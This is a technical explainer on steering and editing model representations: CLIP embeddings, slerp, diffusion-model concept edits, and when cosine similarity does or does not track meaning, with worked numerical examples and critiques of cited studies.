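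Many concepts that people want to steer have only two labeled values, such as French and Spanish, or refusing and complying. A spline through two centroids is a straight line, so manifold steering is no different from steering along a straight line unless someone can find examples in between. Wurgaft and colleagues say that they have yet to test their method on refusal, sycophancy and persuasion, and that it so far covers only next-token predictions. Curveball steering can bend the path between two groups, but it needs much more data. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for their datasets, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva estimated a concept direction from 256 pairs.

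Concepts that vary by degrees are more promising candidates for curved paths. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for age and temperature, and a bowl-shaped surface for color, with hue changing around the bowl. They argue that a single feature from a sparse autoencoder may cover only a patch of such a surface, which would explain why strengthening one feature often steers a model poorly.

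In the text-to-image experiments of *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), increasing the steering strength along a linear direction left the original attribute in place at first, then switched it abruptly to the target. Prompts that described intermediate values of the attribute produced a smooth series of images, so the model could generate the intermediate steps that linear steering skipped.

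## Editing image and text embeddings trained with cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is much better justified for CLIP embeddings than for those of a language model, because CLIP's training adjusts it directly. CLIP embeddings all have length one, so an edit can't go wrong by changing their length, but it can still rotate them too far or in the wrong direction.

### The contrastive loss

For each image in a batch, CLIP computes the cosine similarity with all N captions, divides the results by a number τ, known as the temperature, and converts them into probabilities with softmax. If x is the image's embedding and y₁, …, y_N are the captions' embeddings, the probability of caption j is

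P(j) = exp(cos(x, y_j) / τ) / [exp(cos(x, y₁) / τ) + … + exp(cos(x, y_N) / τ)]

The loss for each image is −log P for its true caption, which is close to zero when that caption gets nearly all the probability. Radford and colleagues also computed the loss for each caption over all N images, and trained on the average of the two losses.

The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its other parameters, determines how much a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with two false ones. At τ = 0.07, the initial value, the true caption gets 77% of the probability. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets more than 99.99%.

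This loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosines. Doubling an embedding before CLIP scales it to length one would not change the loss, and neither would rotating all the embeddings together. Adding 0.1 to every cosine would also leave the loss unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between its inputs. The loss never compares two images or two captions with each other. Training therefore directly supports using cosines to rank captions for an image or images for a caption, but only indirectly supports using them to compare two images.

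### Adding a direction and rescaling

Suppose someone has a photo of a street and wants to find a similar one with snow. She can embed the captions "a street in the snow" and "a street", subtract the second embedding from the first, and scale the difference to length one. Alternatively, she can subtract the average embedding of photos without snow from the average of photos with it. Either way, she gets a direction d, which she adds to her photo's embedding e before rescaling:

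e′ = (e + a d) / ‖e + a d‖

She can then search for the photos with the highest cosine similarity to e′, classify e′ by comparing it with captions, or pass it to an image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings.

Let c = e · d be the photo's concept score. The earlier formula for the norm after an addition, with r = 1, gives √(1 + 2ac + a²), so the edited photo's similarity to any text embedding t is

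cos(e′, t) = (e · t + a d · t) / √(1 + 2ac + a²)

With c = 0 and a = 0.5, the denominator is 1.118. For a caption about a snowy street, with e · t = 0.20 and d · t = 0.30, the similarity rises from 0.20 to (0.20 + 0.15) / 1.118 = 0.31. For a caption about the shops on the street, with e · t = 0.25 and d · t = 0, rescaling lowers the similarity from 0.25 to 0.25 / 1.118 = 0.22, even though the edit is unrelated to shops.

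| Coefficient a | Snow caption | Shop caption | Cosine with the original photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The similarity to the snow caption peaks at a = 1.5 and then slowly declines toward 0.30, the caption's dot product with d. It declines because the caption also describes a street, and a very large edit leaves almost nothing of the street in the embedding.

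For any one edited embedding, rescaling divides all the similarities by the same number, so it can't change the order of search results. It does change probabilities, because the temperature stays the same. At τ = 0.01, two captions unrelated to the edit whose cosines differ by 0.05 have odds of about 148 to 1 before the edit and about 88 to 1 after an edit with a = 0.5. Rescaling can also change which photos a search returns if it returns every photo above a fixed similarity. Projection removal shortens the embedding, so rescaling slightly raises the similarities that the removal did not change.

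As with activations, adding the concept direction and rescaling rotates the embedding. When the concept score c is 0, a coefficient of 0.5 rotates any embedding by 27 degrees, because all the embeddings have the same length.

### Changing words and ink colors

The formula shows what happens for a given d, but the encoder may not have a useful direction for the attribute. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the Stroop task from psychology, in which people see a color word such as RED printed in blue and have to name the ink color.

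One experiment used 100 images, pairing each of ten color words with each of ten ink colors, so that word and ink conflicted in 90 of them. CLIP chose among ten captions about the word, such as "The text says RED", and separately among ten about the ink. On the conflicting images, it chose the right word 97.8% of the time and the right ink only 20.0%. When scrambled letters replaced the words, it chose the right ink about 78% of the time, so it can detect ink color when no color word is present.

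Teker and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all images that shared a feature, such as every word printed in red. Averaging over ten different words leaves little trace of any one of them. For each feature, they kept only the coordinates that varied least among its images. To edit an embedding, they subtracted the average for its current feature, added the average for the target feature, and rescaled the result. According to an appendix, the averages used only images whose word and ink color match. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the main set has only one such image per color, so the word and ink directions would be identical.

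They tried to change each of the 90 conflicting images to each of nine other colors. An edit succeeded if the edited embedding had a higher cosine similarity to the target caption than to the caption for the original feature.

| Edit | Success rate | Average lead of the target caption |
|---|---|---|
| Ink color | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Word | 100% | 0.093 |
| Both | 100% | 0.117 |

Poor ink directions explain the difference between the word and ink edits better than step size does. The vectors for different inks had an average cosine similarity of about 0.79 with one another, so replacing one with another changes relatively little. The word edits were about twice as long as the ink edits (average norms of 6.36 and 2.99), which could account for part of the difference, but ink edits stayed near chance even at twice their usual strength, when they were almost as long as the word edits.

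The definition of success may even overstate how well the ink edits worked, because it ignores which caption scored higher before the edit. Given the word BLUE in red ink, CLIP may well have already scored the caption about blue ink higher. For the word edits, the reported norms must come from embeddings that the researchers had not yet scaled to length one, because the difference between two averages of unit vectors can't be longer than 2. If they added such long vectors to unit-length embeddings, each edit would have overwhelmed the original image, and a 100% success rate would be much less impressive.

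### The gap between images and captions

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, a pattern researchers call the modality gap. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, attribute the finding to a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues. The gap can persist even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions, because the loss depends only on differences between cosines.

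A simplified example shows how. Let g be a unit vector, and suppose that every image embedding is 0.6 g + 0.8 u and every text embedding is −0.6 g + 0.8 w. The unit vectors u and w hold the content and are perpendicular to g. The cosine between an image and a caption is then

−0.36 + 0.64 u · w

The −0.36 is the same for every image-caption pair, so it cancels in the softmax. An image and a perfectly matching caption, with u = w, have a cosine of only 0.28. Two unrelated images, whose content vectors are perpendicular, have a cosine of 0.36, so an image is closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption. Cosines can still rank captions against other captions and images against other images, but comparing an image's score with a caption's score makes no sense.

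Adding a whole caption's embedding to an image's embedding would push it along −g, away from the region where images lie. Subtracting one caption's embedding from another's avoids this, because g cancels. The resulting direction is still imprecise, because training constrains how an image's embedding changes only to the extent that captions reflect the change. For example, snow might change the light in a photo in ways that people rarely describe. That could move the image's embedding in directions along which caption embeddings hardly differ, so the difference between two captions can't supply that part of the change. The difference will also include the effects of wording that have no counterpart in the photo.

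How much this matters depends on how the edited embedding is used. *DCR-TSF* (2026), an image-search method, uses slerp to blend the embedding of a reference photo with that of a requested change, and uses the blend as one of three parts of its query. In the simplified example, a blend halfway between the photo and the text has no component along g. This doesn't affect the ranking of candidate photos, because they all have the same component along g, 0.6. An image generator, however, would receive an embedding unlike that of any real image.

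A common remedy is to subtract the average image embedding from images and the average text embedding from texts, then rescale both. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) computes the text average over the 13,000 most frequent words in a caption collection and the image averages over datasets of 20,000 and 27,000 images. In the simplified example, matching pairs would coincide after this correction. Real image and text embeddings may also spread out in different directions around their averages, which subtracting the averages doesn't correct.

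Directions that come from images avoid the gap. In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) classified birds as land birds or water birds in photos with land or water backgrounds. With captions, the larger CLIP model they tested had an average accuracy of 80.9%, but only 48.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. With directions averaged from labeled photos, its average accuracy was 90.8% and its accuracy on the worst combination was 85.7%. Part of this gain must come from having labeled photos from the same dataset, since the captions were written without any.

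### Combining concepts along arcs

An edit often has to combine concepts, such as "burnt" and "pizza". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) approximates the embeddings of such combinations as sums of one vector per concept, much like arithmetic on word vectors. But a sum of unit vectors generally doesn't lie on the unit sphere. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) adds the vectors on a flat map of the sphere instead.

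They first find the center μ of a set of image embeddings, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared angle to them. Each embedding becomes an arrow on the map, pointing the way to go from μ, with a length equal to the angle in radians. The vector for an attribute or object is a weighted average of the arrows of all images that show it. To combine "burnt" and "pizza", they add the two vectors and travel from μ along the sphere by the length of the sum. If v is the sum, the combined embedding is

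cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v / ‖v‖

Let μ = (0, 0, 1), and let the vectors for "burnt" and "pizza" be (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0). Their sum has length 0.5, so the combined embedding lies 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees) along the arc from μ, at (0.29, 0.38, 0.88). Adding the sum to μ and rescaling to unit length would turn μ by 26.6 degrees instead. The difference grows with distance from μ. Images in MIT-States, a collection of objects in different conditions, lie 0.78 radians from the center on average. A vector of that length turns μ by 45 degrees along the arc, but by only 38 degrees with addition and rescaling.

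Berasi and colleagues report that their arc-based method classifies combinations better than its straight-line counterpart. Compared with ordinary captions, it scored higher on a dataset of shoes (29.3% versus 15.3%) but lower on MIT-States (23.4% versus 26.3%). These scores are the harmonic mean of accuracy on combinations that appeared in the training images and accuracy on combinations that did not.

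They also decoded combined embeddings with unCLIP, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that takes a CLIP embedding as input. Multiplying the "burnt" vector by increasing values from 0 to 2.5 made a generated pizza look more burnt. Some combinations in *Not Only Text* failed, with "tiger" plus "horse" coming out close to a zebra and "dog" plus "forest" close to a bear. The vector for "boat" also seems to have included water.

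Combining the vectors may be unnecessary for recognition. Vaish and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the arc method, instead computed an image's cosine similarity with the attribute and the object separately and added the two scores. These are the harmonic means for the larger CLIP model when it had to choose among all possible combinations:

| Dataset | Captions | Combined vectors | Separate vectors |
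|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 8.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| VAW-CZSL, varied scenes | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Clothing16K, clothes | 91.7% | 58.8% | 92.2% |
| UT-Zappos, shoes | 11.8% | 16.4% | 8.0% |

Scores are low on the first two datasets partly because they have about 28,000 and 238,000 possible combinations. Separate scoring probably helps because it gives the attribute and the object equal weight, whereas the longer vector dominates a sum. Separate scoring did worse on shoes, where materials and shoe types often go together. Editing still needs combined vectors, because an image generator needs a single embedding.

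A single embedding may also be unable to record which attribute belongs to which object. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, show that the ideal embedding for an image of a car and a ball is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length one. This puts it halfway along the arc between them. If a color adds a small vector to its object, a red car with a black ball gives the sum

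car + ball + red + black

which is the same as for a black car with a red ball. An edit that adds "red" can't specify which object should turn red. The proof assumes that the embeddings of all objects sum to roughly zero, and real CLIP embeddings share a common component. That component would be the same for both scenes, though, so the ambiguity would remain. In practice, two CLIP models scored 20% and 22% on one test of matching attributes to objects, where guessing gives 25%. They did better than guessing on two other tests, with scores of 61% to 71% where guessing gives 50%, so real embeddings do retain some of this information.

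Yu and colleagues edited single concepts while keeping the embedding's length fixed. They first whitened the embeddings, shifting and stretching them so that they spread equally in every direction. They then clustered them and used the center of a cluster associated with cats as a direction. Removing an embedding's component along this direction suppressed the cat in the image that unCLIP generated, and amplifying the component made the cat more prominent. They showed these effects in individual pictures, without measurements.

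Another of their experiments suggests caution about judging edits by generated images, because decoding changes the content even without an edit. After six rounds of encoding and decoding, 1,000 photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with their originals. Resetting the length of the whitened embedding in each round raised this to 0.62. Moving its direction back toward the nearest clusters helped more than resetting length alone, raising the average to 0.67.

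### Slerp and caption-derived edits in image generators

Researchers used slerp in image generators well before CLIP because of vector norms, not because cosine similarity measures meaning. Many generators turn a random vector into an image, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. In 512 dimensions, nearly all such vectors have a norm close to √512 ≈ 22.6. The midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a norm of about 16, which almost never occurs in training. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) recommended slerp because it keeps intermediate vectors typical of those used in training, and found that it produced sharper images.

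A vector of typical length does not guarantee a good image. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) argues that slerp paths can be needlessly long and pass through images that have little in common with either endpoint. When the endpoints are nearly opposite, a tiny change in one can also send the path around a different side of the sphere. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) cites poor results from slerp between vectors recovered from real photos rather than drawn at random. In its own test, vectors whose coordinates were all equal failed to produce proper images, even though they had the most likely length. Slerp is still used, and *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) applies it between the embeddings of two image classes, holding the random vector fixed, to turn one kind of object gradually into another.

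StyleCLIP (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) connected CLIP to StyleGAN, an image generator known for realistic faces. One of its methods subtracts the CLIP embedding of one caption, such as "a face", from that of another, such as "a smiling face", to get a direction. It then finds which of StyleGAN's internal coordinates move the CLIP embeddings of generated images in that direction, and changes only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that the difference between two captions points roughly the same way as the difference between the corresponding images. This can be true despite the modality gap, but it isn't guaranteed. When the directions differ, the threshold limits the damage by leaving most of the generator's coordinates unchanged.

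### Concept edits inside diffusion models

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image emerges. The network that removes the noise has an activation for every position in the image, and researchers can add concept directions to these activations as they do in language models. The network's training doesn't use the cosines of these activations, so CLIP's loss doesn't justify relying on their cosines here.

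Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at an early, a middle and a late point of a 50-step process. To make apples appear only in the bottom-right quarter of an image, they strengthened the features for apples at positions in that quarter and suppressed them everywhere else. No single strength β worked for every object, so they scaled it by the local norm:

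β_ij = β ‖z_ij‖

Here z_ij is the list of feature strengths that the sparse autoencoder assigns to the activation at position (i, j). With β = 0.3, a position where this list has norm 20 gets a coefficient of 6, and one with norm 5 gets 1.5. This resembles keeping the ratio a/r constant in additive steering, except that the norm is that of the feature strengths, not the activation. For style changes, which affect the whole image, Tinaz and colleagues divided each local norm by the sum over all positions.

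The effect of an edit also depended on its timing. Early edits could rearrange the objects in the image. Edits in the middle of the process could still change the style but not the layout, and late edits affected only fine texture. Therefore, no single strength is right for a concept throughout the process, even after adjusting for length.

Large edits also change attributes other than the intended one. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) increased the strength of a smile direction from Asyrp, an earlier method that adds a learned shift to the activations. The smile grew, but the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender changed too. Their own method, CASL, limits the shift to a few sparse-autoencoder features closely associated with the concept.

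They used classifiers to measure how much each attribute changed, and defined precision as the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in the others. They also used a face-recognition network to score how similar the edited face was to the original. Reconstructing a face without editing it gave a similarity of 0.94.

| Edit | Precision, Asyrp | Precision, CASL | Face similarity, Asyrp | Face similarity, CASL |
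|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 4.47 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Weaker edits, which would preserve more of a face, probably don't explain any of CASL's advantage for smiling, because both methods' images matched the caption equally well according to CLIP. The results for noses are much less convincing, because even with CASL the other attributes changed almost as much on average as the nose did. Both methods learn edits by comparing the change in an image's CLIP embedding with the difference between two captions' embeddings. An imprecise caption direction can therefore affect the result, even though neither method adds it to the image's embedding.

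## When cosine similarity does not measure meaning

CLIP learns by adjusting cosines, but many models learn by adjusting dot products, and researchers compute cosines from the learned vectors only afterwards. Training fixes the dot products that determine the predictions, but it may not fix the angles between the vectors. If it doesn't, the cosine between two vectors depends partly on arbitrary details of training.

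### Rescaling that changes cosines but not predictions

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that this happens in a simple kind of recommender system. The system learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose cosine is 0.71. If we triple the second coordinate of every film and divide the second coordinate of every user by three, every dot product between a user and a film stays the same, so no prediction changes. For example, a user at (2, 3) moves to (2, 1), and their dot product with the first film is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5 before the change and 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 after it. But the films are now at (1, 3) and (1, 0), and their cosine is 0.32. Dividing the films' second coordinate by three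 and tripling the users' would instead have raised the cosine to 0.95.

Whether training allows this depends on its regularization, a penalty on large numbers that discourages a model from fitting noise. Let X be the table of data, with a row for each user and a column for each film. The model approximates X by X A Bᵀ, where the rows of X A are the user vectors and the rows of B are the film vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives:

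product penalty: ‖X − X A Bᵀ‖² + λ ‖A Bᵀ‖²

separate penalties: ‖X − X A Bᵀ‖² + λ (‖X A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If D is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with A D and B with B D⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = A Bᵀ. The product penalty depends on A and B only through this product, so training does not favor one scaling over another.

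If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero, even though the recommendations do not change.

Penalizing the user and film coordinates separately removes this freedom. Suppose the squared second coordinates add up to 4 across users and 4 across films, for a penalty of 8. Tripling the films' coordinates and dividing the users' by three would raise the penalty to 36 + 0.44 = 36.44. Training therefore settles on one scaling, which makes the cosines unique. But that scaling results from the penalty rather than from any fact about the films, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best measure of similarity.

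"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" also simulates 20,000 users and 1,000 items that belong to five known clusters. The cosine similarities between items looked very different across three reasonable scalings, and different again when A and B were penalized separately. The paper suggests training on cosine similarity directly, standardizing the data before training, or computing cosines between rows of X A Bᵀ, which don't depend on the scaling matrix D.

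The proof covers only linear matrix factorization, the model described here. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but do not prove it.

### Which angles a transformer fixes

The output vectors of a Llama model can be rescaled in much the same way. Doubling one of the final RMSNorm's learned gains and halving the same coordinate in every output vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between output vectors. Penalties on individual weights, which are common in deep learning, may favor one scaling, as the separate penalties do for films.

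Attention layers allow even more changes that leave the output the same. They compare tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match has no effect on the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* applies this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function.

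Cosines in the residual stream are less arbitrary. RMSNorm divides by the stream's Euclidean length, so stretching one coordinate would change the normalized input, and later weights could not generally undo the change. Rotating the whole stream or scaling it uniformly can leave the model's behavior intact, and both preserve cosines. Steering methods that work on the stream therefore use a well-defined angle, but that angle need not track meaning.

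*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some reason to expect that cosine similarity will often measure meaning. The paper argues that gradient descent, the procedure that trains these models, tends toward solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't require this.

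### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with one chosen for its meaning. They start from the requirement that concepts which can vary freely, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. For two concept directions s and t, estimated from the output vectors of word pairs, their causal inner product is

⟨s, t⟩ = sᵀ Σ⁻¹ t

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. The causal inner product divides each term by its coordinate's variance, which gives 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular under it.

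The inverse covariance comes from an assumption about words. Learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues therefore assume that readings of the two concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The reading of a concept from an output vector u is l · u, where l is the vector that steers the concept when added to the model's final activation. They take l = Σ⁻¹ s, the vector they added in the "king" and "queen" experiment. If m = Σ⁻¹ t is the steering vector for the other concept, the covariance of the two readings is

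lᵀ Σ m = (Σ⁻¹ s)ᵀ Σ (Σ⁻¹ t) = sᵀ Σ⁻¹ t

The readings are uncorrelated exactly when the causal inner product is zero.

This also solves the rescaling problem, because Σ changes to match any stretch of the output vectors. Tripling the second coordinate in the example changes the directions to (2, 3) and (2, −3) and that coordinate's variance to 9, but the inner product is still 4/4 − 9/9 = 0. However, the theory leaves one free number per dimension in the inner product, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

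The evidence came from 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. The capitalization direction overlapped with most language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all its nouns. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not.

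Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence, however, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises this objection using the code from a follow-up paper on categories by Park and others. That code whitens the output vectors so that the ordinary dot product of two directions equals their causal inner product. Words for joy had components near zero along the direction for sadness, although one might expect negative ones. Categories of random objects, such as toasters and penguins, looked equally perpendicular, as did categories built from untrained output vectors.

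The sadness direction may separate words for sadness from all other words, in which case "bliss" belongs near zero along with "chair". That would explain the result for joy, but not why untrained vectors pass the same test.

The exceptions to perpendicularity are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that whitening can make unrelated directions perpendicular, so they looked at which directions still overlapped. Directions with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the exceptions followed known similarities between languages. Random vectors would not produce that pattern, which shows that the output vectors encode how languages are related, though not that the causal inner product is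 the best way to measure it. Adding the directions shifted the odds between words but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that no single inner product is enough, because two vectors are close if they lead to similar predictions, and how much a step changes the predictions depends on where it starts. Their alternative, dual steering, takes the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each token. It moves this average along a probe's weights, then finds the activation that produces the new average. They prove that, for a given change in the probe's score, this method changes the predictions as little as possible, as measured by a standard divergence between probability distributions.

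In Gemma 3 4B, adding a probe's weights directly to the activation to steer toward third-person verbs also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering needs a good probe, and its theory applies only where the vector feeds directly into a softmax, so it does not cover steering in the middle layers.

### A shared component can inflate every cosine

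Even when the angle between activations is well defined, it can be nearly useless for comparing them. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, reports that random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in GPT-2. The vectors are spread unevenly across directions, which researchers call anisotropy. One common cause is a large component that all the vectors share.

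Two vectors that differ from their collection's mean in opposite directions can still have a cosine similarity near 1 if the mean is large compared with those differences. For example, suppose a collection with mean (10, 0, 0) contains the vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, 0). The cosine of the first and second is 100/101 ≈ 0.990, and the cosine of the first and third is 99/101 ≈ 0.980. Subtracting the mean gives (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0), and the cosines become 0 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

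If researchers don't also subtract the mean from the activations, and the component that all activations share lies partly along s, that component raises or lowers every concept score. Spherical Steering's gate could then open or close for reasons unrelated to truthfulness.

Subtracting the mean doesn't always make cosine similarity a good measure of meaning. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, the cosine between two centered vectors will be near 1 or −1, depending mainly on whether they have the same sign in that coordinate. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for 41% of the variance.

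Parupudi tested when this matters, using 19 text encoders, 19 ways of comparing vectors and seven datasets of human-labelled sentence pairs. The encoders ranged from small models trained for search to language models with 7 billion parameters. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of its variance, and nine of the encoders were crowded. The scores in the table are rank correlations between the computed similarities and the labels.

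| Encoders | Cosine | Lead of the best alternative | Cosine without the top ten directions | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 well spread | 0.602 | 0.001 | 0.588 | about 0 |
| 9 crowded | 0.324 | 0.055 | 0.417 | 0.007 |

For well-spread encoders, no alternative measure beat cosine by a useful margin. For crowded ones, the best alternatives compared the order of the coordinates or added up absolute differences, so one huge coordinate could not dominate. Removing the ten directions with the most variance eliminated 87% of these alternatives' lead over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause cosine's disadvantage, although removing them also removes any meaning they carry. On well-spread encoders, removing the ten highest-variance directions made cosine slightly worse.

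Across encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the alternatives' lead over cosine similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The training method was a weaker predictor. E5-Mistral's vectors are crowded even though it was trained using cosines, and multilingual BERT's are well spread even though it was not. Scaling every vector to length one hardly changed the results, so vector length did not explain the lead either. The study used short, mostly English texts and compared sentences with each other, not activations with concept directions.

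After centering and whitening, a cosine can also be split into interpretable parts. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, rotate whitened word vectors so that their coordinates are as independent as possible, and many of the new axes have a recognizable theme. For example, the words "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. An axis about the spectrum contributes 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296 to that total, an axis about chemistry contributes 0.030, and an axis about boxing contributes 0.014, perhaps because of the sport's weight classes. So one cosine can combine several shared meanings with some coincidences.

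### Edits that work in nearly perpendicular directions

If cosine similarity measured meaning reliably, different methods for finding the direction of "coffee" should agree. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues tested this in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), using four language models and ten topics, including coffee, snow and yoga. They counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the model's text.

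Probes and mean-difference steering vectors pointed in similar directions, probably because the researchers estimated both from the same 200 pairs of sentences. Edits made with the logit lens, which decodes an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the final one, were closely aligned with edits made with the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction. But edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to both, even when all of the edits succeeded.

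Two edits can work equally well without resembling each other, because an edit's effect depends on its dot product with whatever later layers respond to. Suppose later layers detect coffee by adding the first two coordinates of an activation. Moving by (1, 0, 0) or by (0, 1, 0) raises that sum by 1, even though the two moves are perpendicular. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the lenses capture the next token, while autoencoders, probes and steering vectors tend to capture the tokens already in the text.

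The measurement may also exaggerate the disagreement. The edit was measured as the difference between the edited activation and the original one. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so this difference includes reconstruction error as well as the intended change. Subtracting the unedited reconstruction instead of the original activation would have isolated that change.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* explains why the cosine between a probe and a mean difference depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If one coordinate of every activation doubles, the mean difference doubles in that coordinate, but the probe's weight on it must halve to give the same output. For example, if both vectors are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Doubling the second coordinate of the activations changes the mean difference to (1, 2) and the probe to (1, 0.5), which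 lowers the cosine to 0.8. The comparison is therefore meaningful only if something fixes the relative scale of the coordinates, as RMSNorm does in the residual stream.

A high cosine may also reflect how often two concepts appear together in a dataset's photos more than how similar their meanings are. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that concepts that often appear together, such as "beard" and "mustache", have similar directions, while "mustache" and "makeup" have opposite ones.

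### Steering vectors and the circle of human values

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that angles between concept directions are meaningful. It uses a theory by the psychologist Schwartz that places human values around a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, are close together, while conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, are far apart.

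They used 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. The theory predicts a cosine of cos(18°) = 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. For each value, they sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral, and extracted a steering vector. Because every vector contrasts answers that express a value with neutral ones, all 20 share a component that is not specific to any value. They subtracted the average of the 20 vectors to remove it, then computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs.

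The table shows the rank correlation between these cosines and the theoretical ones in Qwen3.5 9B. The first four methods compute a vector from differences between activations. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer instead compute one intended to make the desired answers more likely.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in sparse-autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
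| Mean difference in activations (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer, which follows a learned path | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that the vectors reproduce the circle only roughly. Its p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it is calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although each vector appears in 19 of them. Shuffling the names of the values many times and recomputing the correlation each time would be a fairer test. Still, the gap between the two groups of methods also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, with new examples and with paraphrased ones. With CAA, the correlation rose with model size within two model families.

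Related values often occur in the same argument, which could make their vectors similar, as with "beard" and "mustache". Abootorabi and colleagues tested this on a subset chosen to favor examples labeled with a single value. The correlations fell for both the steering vectors and the plain activations, but the gap between the methods remained. Shared examples may explain part of the circle, but probably not all of it.

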